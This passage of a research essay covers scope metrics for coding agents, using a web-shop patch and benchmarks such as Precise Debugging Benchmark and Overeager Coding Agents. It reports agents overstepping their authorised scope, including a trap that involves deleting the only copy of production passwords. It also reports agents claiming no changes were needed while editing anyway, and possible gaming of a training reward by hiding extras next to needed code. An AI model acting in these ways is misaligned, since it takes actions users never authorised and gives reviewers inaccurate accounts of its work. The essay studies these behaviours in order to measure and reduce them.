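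There is some reason to doubt their most striking figure. They report that agents often said the code needed no changes but edited it in the same turn, and that on the student projects Opus made an edit in 71.7% of the turns where it said this. They found these statements with a keyword search, which flagged about 600 replies across all 3,000 turns. About 170 of those replies came with an edit. The researchers count these 170 as false alarms when they rate the search, but as self-contradictions when they rate the agents. The 170 may include replies where an agent made a small edit and then wrote "the rest is already clean", which is not a contradiction.

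They also propose ways to detect pointless edits automatically. One is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Another is to check whether the edit improves a quality measure such as complexity or coupling. If the behaviour is the same and no measure improves, the edit is probably pointless.

In the web shop, these checks would flag the renaming of `amt`, which changes no output and no measure. That seems right, but they would also flag the renaming of `dollars`, because the measures ignore what names mean. Moving the currency symbols into a shared function would pass if the measures included duplicated code. The guard, the rounding fix and the updated email call all change what the shop does, which would be a fault in a refactoring, but the shop needs the updated email call. The checks assume that the code was correct before the edit, so they suit requests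 to refactor and can't judge a patch that has to change behaviour.

### What the AI companies advise

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish suggested wording for developers to put in their agents' instructions. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested, and it suggests telling the model to make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". That wording would allow the updated email call and rule out the rounding fix. Anthropic also advises against having the model add comments or type annotations to code that it didn't otherwise change.

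Yet Opus 4.6 had the smallest excess of any model that Zhu and colleagues tested. Both findings can be true, because a ten-line function with one planted bug leaves little room for extra files or needless flexibility. A model that does well on single functions may still add too much when working in a whole repository.

The advice still applies to newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers similar wording to prevent unrequested tidying when the model is set to work harder on routine tasks. It also suggests telling the model to report its findings and wait to be asked for a fix when a user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud. The guide to Opus 5 warns that the model can add steps nobody requested or substitute its own judgement about what the task should be.

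OpenAI leaves more to the developer, who should tell the model how narrowly to scope a change. Its suggested rule on tests is stricter than many projects' habits. The model should skip new tests unless the user asked for them, the repository requires them, or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss. The euro test in unit 7 would meet the last condition because the old test checks only dollars.

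For long tasks without supervision, the same guide suggests telling the model to have a "bias towards action" and to take the next steps itself, within the scope of the task. That is sensible for an agent that would otherwise stop to ask permission to run the tests. But the instruction resembles the prompt that made agents in FixedBench edit finished code more often, so a developer who uses it should probably also tell the model that finding nothing to change is an acceptable result.

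Long lists of prohibitions may matter less than they did. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But an evaluation that checks only whether the code works would not detect an increase in extra edits, so a team that shortens its own instructions should compare the patches as well as the scores.

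## What a scope metric should accept, report and flag

To tell whether its agent has started adding more than it should, a team needs a score that treats the updated email call differently from the rounding fix. Besides removing edits one at a time, researchers have compared patches with a known correct answer, counted changed lines that no test executes, and stated the permitted scope in the prompt to see whether the agent keeps to it. Each method works in the setting it was designed for but would misjudge at least one of the web shop's fourteen units.

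### Comparing a patch with a reference

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) turns working programs into debugging tasks by having language models plant bugs in them and keeping only the bugs that make the tests fail. In the main set, each program has one to four bugs, each on a single line. Every bug has a known correct edit, so the benchmark can measure recall and precision as well as test results. Recall is the share of the bugs that the tested model fixed, and precision is the share of its edited lines that the repair needed.

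To check whether a model fixed a bug, the scoring program applies the known repairs for all the other bugs, adds the model's nearest edit for this one, and runs the tests. If they pass, it searches for the smallest part of the model's edit that still works. Suppose a model edits ten lines to fix two bugs. If each fix needs only one of those lines, precision is 2/10, or 0.2. If each of the model's fixes needs three lines, precision is 0.6, because the benchmark allows two more lines per bug than the known repair.

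These are the scores of four models from 2025, all of which had instructions to make minimal edits:

| Model | Programs passing the tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |

The four are within about three points of each other on the tests, but their precision differs by more than thirty points. The absolute numbers somewhat understate performance, because the researchers dropped 1,838 of the original 7,589 programs after at least seven of nine models handled them perfectly. On a smaller set with longer bugs, some of them in real repositories, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%.

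Experienced Python programmers mostly agreed with this measure. They rated repairs from 1 to 5 for how targeted they were, and the rank correlation between their ratings and precision was 0.72. In a sample of repairs that fixed every bug but had imperfect precision, about two thirds of the edits changed code that was already correct, and a tenth added redundant checks. In 1.9% of cases, the model lost marks for fixing a real bug that was missing from the answer key, which was unfair because the task was to debug the program. Marking down the web shop's rounding fix would be fair, because nobody asked that agent to look for bugs.

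The benchmark avoids collateral edits by using bugs that are independent of one another, so fixing one never forces an edit elsewhere. In a repository, the reference has to include the forced edits, or the score will count them as excess.

Suppose the reference for the web shop is a patch by the shop's own developer, with formatting changes removed. It contains units 1 to 9, but its `format_price` looks up the currency symbol in a short list, so it needs no library. The agent's patch then has a precision of 9/14, or 0.64, and a recall of 1. The table compares it with two smaller patches. The last column is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which DoGBench also uses for documentation.

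| Patch | Precision | Recall | What happens in the shop | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen units | 0.64 | 1 | Everything works | 0.78 |
| Unit 1 alone | 1 | 0.11 | The cart, the invoice and the email stop with errors | 0.20 |
| Units 1 to 9 without the email call | 1 | 0.89 | Order confirmations stop | 0.94 |

Ranked by precision alone, the patch that keeps the shop working comes last, so a metric has to count both unneeded edits and missing ones. Averaging precision and recall isn't enough, because the patch that stops the confirmations still scores much higher than the complete one. Recall gives a missing email call the same weight as an outdated reference page, and three unneeded edits lower the score more than one missing edit that breaks the shop.

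A reference patch is also only one way to do the job. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, 16.5% of the repairs that passed the tests had imperfect recall, usually because the model had rewritten so much that the scoring program couldn't match its edits to the bugs. Similarly, if the web shop's agent had moved the cart and invoice calls into one shared helper, a comparison with the developer's patch might report two missing updates even though the shop worked.

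### Counting changed lines that no test runs

An older metric, ExcessCode, needs only a test suite. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with CanItEdit, a benchmark of 105 hand-written Python editing problems. ExcessCode is the fraction of changed lines that the tests do not run, counting only edits that pass. The idea is that if a program passes every test without running a line, it probably didn't need that line. This is reasonable for CanItEdit because its tests had to run every line of the reference solution.

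The published numbers are hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored 0.15 with detailed instructions, and one small model scored 2.79 with brief ones. A fraction can't exceed 1, so these are presumably percentages, which would mean that nearly all the models' code ran. The code in the paper's appendix also differs from the definition. It divides the number of unrun lines in the whole program by the length of a line-by-line comparison, which includes unchanged lines.

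In the web shop, ExcessCode would count the updated email call and the rounding fix against the agent, since no test runs either. It would not count the renamed variable, because the tests run the invoice code. Goel and colleagues object that such measures equate code that the tests execute with code that the task requires.

Some researchers still use the metric. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) reports it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) uses CanItEdit but reports only the pass rate.

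*Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) suggests that the benchmarks it audits would reveal little about collateral edits even with a better metric. It screened more than 150 code benchmarks and found two that test single-file edits from human-written instructions, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench. Neither has any problems about documentation, build settings or routine maintenance, although such work makes up 31.4% of human pull requests in the paper's comparison data. Because each problem stays within one file, the benchmarks also can't test whether a model updates callers in other files.

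CanItEdit's tests are thorough. EDIT-Bench's are less thorough, and the auditors examined 39 problems whose tests run less than three quarters of the edited lines. In 59% of these, the tests would not detect a change outside the part that the user asked the model to edit. In one problem, the model has to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model that also changed the sizes of the network's filters would pass.

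Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur recommend tests that check what an edit preserves as well as what it adds. In the web shop, a script that computes a few hundred discounts before and after the patch would expose the rounding fix without flagging the email call.

### Writing the scope into the prompt

A benchmark can also state in the prompt what the agent may do and record anything it does beyond that. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how stating these limits affects the measurement. Its scenarios are ordinary requests with a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest.

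They built 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except that one had a paragraph setting out the scope of the user's consent. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three different models:

| Model | Overstepped, with the scope stated | Overstepped, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With the paragraph in place, the benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can follow a written list. Removing it means the agent has to work out the limits, as it does in ordinary use. The size of the effect depends on the scenarios. In a larger set of 500 that also varied the wording, files and traps, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

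*Precise Debugging Benchmark* found a similar effect for edits. When the researchers dropped the instruction to keep edits minimal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. So precision scores are comparable only if the prompts set the same limits on edits. A team that wants to know how its agent behaves should test it with the prompts its programmers write.

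The program around the model mattered even more in Qu and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. But Goel and colleagues found that changing the agent program hardly affected how much unneeded code a model wrote. A likely reason is that a permission prompt can stop an agent from deleting a file, but not from making a needless rename in a file it is allowed to edit.

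Qu and colleagues define an overeager action as one that the prompt does not authorise, "explicitly or implicitly", and that changes something or reads sensitive data. The definition does not specify which edits a request implicitly authorises. In their benchmark, the person who builds a scenario decides this in advance. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where somebody can list the limits before the run. For a code change, that would mean finding every caller first, which is much of the work the user is delegating.

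A cruder limit can be worse than none. If the prompt for the web shop said "edit only `pricing.py`", an agent that obeyed would leave the email broken but could still make the rounding fix, because the discount function is in that file.

The next table shows how each measure treats three of the units.

| Measure | Email call (unit 4) | Currency library (unit 10) | Rounding fix (unit 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
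| Comparison with the developer's patch | Accepts | Counts against | Counts against |
| Changed lines that no test runs | Counts against | Ignores | Counts against |
| Removal, judged by the tests | Counts against | Accepts | Counts against |
| Removal, judged by tests and behaviour checks | Accepts | Accepts | Counts against |
| "Edit only `pricing.py`" | Counts against | Counts against | Accepts |

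Comparing the agent's change with a reference separates the email call from the rounding fix, and so does removing parts of the change and checking behaviour. The two methods give different results for the library, because the agent's version of `format_price` needs it and the developer's version does not. Choosing between those results requires some account of what the user agreed to by making the request.

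### Whether a request authorises the edits it forces

The user never mentioned `email.py`. The case that the agent may edit it anyway goes like this:

1. The user asked for a result, namely a `format_price` that requires a currency, in a shop that still works.
2. Nobody can produce that result without updating the callers.
3. Asking somebody for a result gives them permission to do what is necessary to produce it.
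4. So the agent had permission to update the callers.

The user wrote only the part about the argument, not "in a shop that still works." Adding those words is a safe guess because hardly anybody wants a broken shop, but it can be wrong. Some programmers change a signature on purpose to see what breaks, and others plan to update the callers themselves. A user with either plan would have to tell the agent, which couldn't learn it from the repository.

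Whether the callers have to change is a question of fact. The agent can answer it by finding the calls and trying them.

The principle that delegating a result also authorises the means to it is old. In a passage of *The Federalist* No. 44 reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 18*, James Madison defended the powers of the proposed American government by arguing that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised". American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a similar rule. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a chapter of a law textbook, quotes it from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law. An agent may do what the principal (the person who delegates) has asked for, and also "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them.

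In the textbook's example, a driver who has to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system. Without a rule like this, users would have to list the consequences of every request, and the user in the web shop would need to know about the email before asking for the change.

"Incidental" covers more than "necessary". In the textbook's example, an auctioneer may accept bids because that is how auctioneers normally sell things. Similarly, a programmer who changes a function in a project that documents its functions would normally correct the function's page, so unit 8 is within the request even though the shop runs without it.

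The legal rule depends on the principal's objectives, and an act can benefit the principal without serving those objectives. According to the textbook, someone told to repair a car's brakes has no authority to open a laboratory for new braking technology. The rounding fix oversteps much less, and is closer to a mechanic replacing a worn tyre while repairing the brakes. The tyre may well need replacing, but most owners would expect a phone call first.

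An explicit instruction overrides the implied permission. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has a duty to follow the principal's lawful instructions. If the user had written "don't touch `email.py`", the agent could not follow that instruction and also deliver the working shop the user requested. It should then leave the file alone and tell the user that the email will fail.

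The Restatement applies here only by analogy, because it deals with people and companies and with legal consequences such as contracts. It doesn't settle how software should behave, but it is useful because it records how courts have understood ordinary instructions when someone did more than they literally said.

### Shorter routes and surprising costs

One objection is that few edits are strictly necessary, because there is usually another way to do the task. For example, an agent that added a required currency argument to a function and updated its callers could have given the argument a default value instead, so that no caller needed an update.

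In the web shop example, the user asked for a required argument, which rules out a default, so this objection does not apply. It is much stronger for the vaguer request "Make format_price support euros", where the agent updates thirty callers because of its own design choice.

In such cases, the legal rule lets an agent choose any reasonable means. For example, a driver who is allowed to buy petrol may choose the petrol station. A coding agent may likewise pick either design, but a reviewer should see the choice, with the thirty edits listed under it. The same applies to the currency library.

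One of the textbook's exercises shows how much a choice like that can matter. A photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager understands that this permission doesn't cover any other kind of agreement. One cheque has a line printed on the back saying that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Students have to decide whether permission to endorse cheques extends to giving up those claims. Coding tasks raise a similar question, because permission to write a function doesn't obviously include permission to take on a new supplier of code.

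The other objection is that a request can turn out to be far bigger than the user imagined. Suppose `format_price` has 400 callers, some of which belong to other teams. Under the argument, the user authorised the edits to all of them because every edit is forced. But the user probably expected a change of a few lines, and might have settled for a default value if they had known how many callers there were.

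This argument needs a limit. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". The rule fits this case only loosely, since the shop hasn't changed and the agent has merely learned how big the job is. But the reason behind the rule applies, because the permission rested on a guess about what the user wanted, and the agent now has evidence that the guess may be wrong.

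An agent in this position should stop and ask, and tell the user the facts that would affect the decision, including that the change takes 400 edits in these teams' code while a default would take one. The Restatement sets a similar standard of disclosure for agents who want a principal's consent to a conflict of interest. If nobody is available to ask, the agent can finish the change on a separate branch, a copy of the code that doesn't affect the main version, and state the number of edits at the top of its message.

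A fixed number of edits would be a poor trigger for the question, because some large patches carry out a single decision that the user has already made, such as the moves to a new logging framework in *CodePlan*. Forced edits to code that other people own, or to a published interface, are probably a better reason to stop and ask.

### A three-way rule

The following rule is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested it against reviewers' judgements.

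- Accept an edit if any good patch for the request would need it or a close equivalent.
- Report an edit if a good patch could do without it, but it follows from an accepted edit, either because the agent's chosen design relies on it or because one of the project's tools made it.
- Flag any other edit.

A reported edit does not lower the agent's score and appears as a line in the summary for the reviewer. A flagged edit may be worth keeping, but the reviewer has to decide.

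| Unit | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New signature | Accept | The wording of the request |
| 2 to 4. Updated calls | Accept | Each call stops with an error if it keeps its old form |
| 5. Import for the invoice | Accept | The invoice stops with an error without it |
| 6. Old test | Accept | The request contradicts the one-argument call, and the expected text is unchanged |
| 7. Euro test | Accept | The shop's written rule that new behaviour needs a test |
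| 8. Reference page | Accept | The old page shows a call that no longer works |
| 9. Type stubs | Accept | The project's script produces the same file, and the project keeps it up to date |
| 10. Currency library | Report | `format_price` fails without it, but a short list of symbols would have been enough |
| 11. Reformatted lines | Report | The project's formatter makes the same changes, and the shop works without them |
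| 12. Renamed variable | Flag | Nothing else in the patch relies on it |
| 13. Guard for a missing price | Flag | No caller passes a missing price, and the request doesn't mention one |
| 14. Rounding fix | Flag | Discounts change, and euro prices work either way |

No single check supplies all of this evidence. A removal test can show that an edit matters if something runs the code, but it can't show whether the request or the agent's own design made it matter. A person or a language model has to judge that by thinking of another reasonable patch or comparing the agent's patch with a developer's. The regeneration test is enough for tool output. A written rule is the easiest evidence to check, because the agent can quote it.

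Several verdicts would change if the facts were different. If the shop had no rule about tests, unit 7 would move from accept to report, because it tests an accepted edit but a good patch could omit it. If continuous integration rejected unformatted files, unit 11 would be accepted. If the renamed variable had been called `dollars`, the request would have made its name misleading, so the rename would at least deserve a report.

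The weakest point in the rule is the phrase "a close equivalent". A strict reading would give the import in unit 5 the same verdict as the library, because the agent could have taken the currency from the order without an import. The rule accepts the import because every good patch has to get a currency to the invoice somehow, and this one uses a setting that the shop already has. The library is new code that the team will have to maintain. Reasonable people could draw this line elsewhere, which is one reason the report verdict should carry no penalty. Without a penalty, a mistake between accept and report takes a reviewer a few seconds and doesn't train the agent to do anything different.

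### Turning the verdicts into a score

The agent's patch has nine accepted units, two reported units and three flagged units. Precision excludes the reported units, so it is 9/12, or 0.75. Without the flagged units, it would be 1.

A report should give the number of flagged units alongside precision, because precision also depends on how many edits the request requires. If the shop had thirty callers instead of three, the patch would have 36 accepted units, and the same three unrequested edits would give a precision of 0.92, even though the reviewer's extra work would be the same.

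A scope metric should handle missing edits separately, because an average can hide them. If the program breaks without the missing edit, as with the email call, the patch should fail outright, just as it would if it failed a test. A missing edit that only the project's practice requires, such as the reference page, can go on a list for the reviewer.

Goel and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish code necessity beside the share of tasks solved, and that comparisons of agents' and developers' patch sizes count tests separately from code. Both recommendations also suit these scores. If two agents each solve 80% of their tasks, the solve rate alone doesn't show that one has one flagged unit in every ten patches and the other has three in every patch.

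A training reward could work the same way. For example, a patch that breaks anything could earn 0, and a complete patch could earn 1 minus 0.1 for each flagged unit, but never less than 0.5. The web shop's patch would earn 0.7, the same patch without its extras would earn 1, and a tidy patch that breaks the email would earn 0. The numbers are arbitrary, but the floor matters because it ensures that a complete patch with many extras always beats a tidy one that doesn't work. The formula that Zhu, Lim and Kan used for single functions has no such floor.

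This reward is only as reliable as the check for breakage. If training runs only the existing tests, the patch that breaks the email earns a reward of 1. A developer who doesn't have the resources for scripts that exercise every caller should probably leave scope out of the reward.

### Where the rule gives no answer

The rule works only if the request has some limits. If the user writes "clean up `pricing.py`", the guard and perhaps even the rounding fix carry out the request, so the rule can flag neither. A benchmark can avoid such requests, but users often make them. For these, a metric can only check that the edits stay in that file and that the agent reports any change in behaviour in its message.

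It also checks only the edits that exist. Detecting that the email call is missing requires a list of the edits that should be there. A developer's patch can supply that list, but ordinary work doesn't come with one. The usual substitute is a search for callers, which misses some affected code and lists a lot that needs no change. A text search for `format_price` would be enough in the web shop, but in a large project, a report that nothing is missing is less reliable than a report that something is.

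Some bugs are harmless until a request makes them matter. Suppose the discount function rounds to two decimal places, and the user asks for the currency argument because the shop will eventually sell in yen, where prices are whole numbers. A discounted price could then come out as ¥1050.50. The user asked only for the argument, so correcting the discount function isn't necessary today, but the shop will need the correction before it sells in yen. Whether the edit belongs in this patch depends on plans that the repository doesn't contain, so the agent should ask.

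A single unit can also contain changes that deserve different verdicts, as it would if the guard were directly below the currency lookup. An agent in training could learn to avoid flags by placing extras next to necessary code. Judging each line separately would prevent this, but it would require many more test runs and produce many more fragments that make no sense on their own.

An accepted edit may still be wrong. For example, the rule accepts the invoice call in unit 3, which mishandles old dollar invoices. A reviewer with limited time should spend some of it on the accepted edits that involved a choice.
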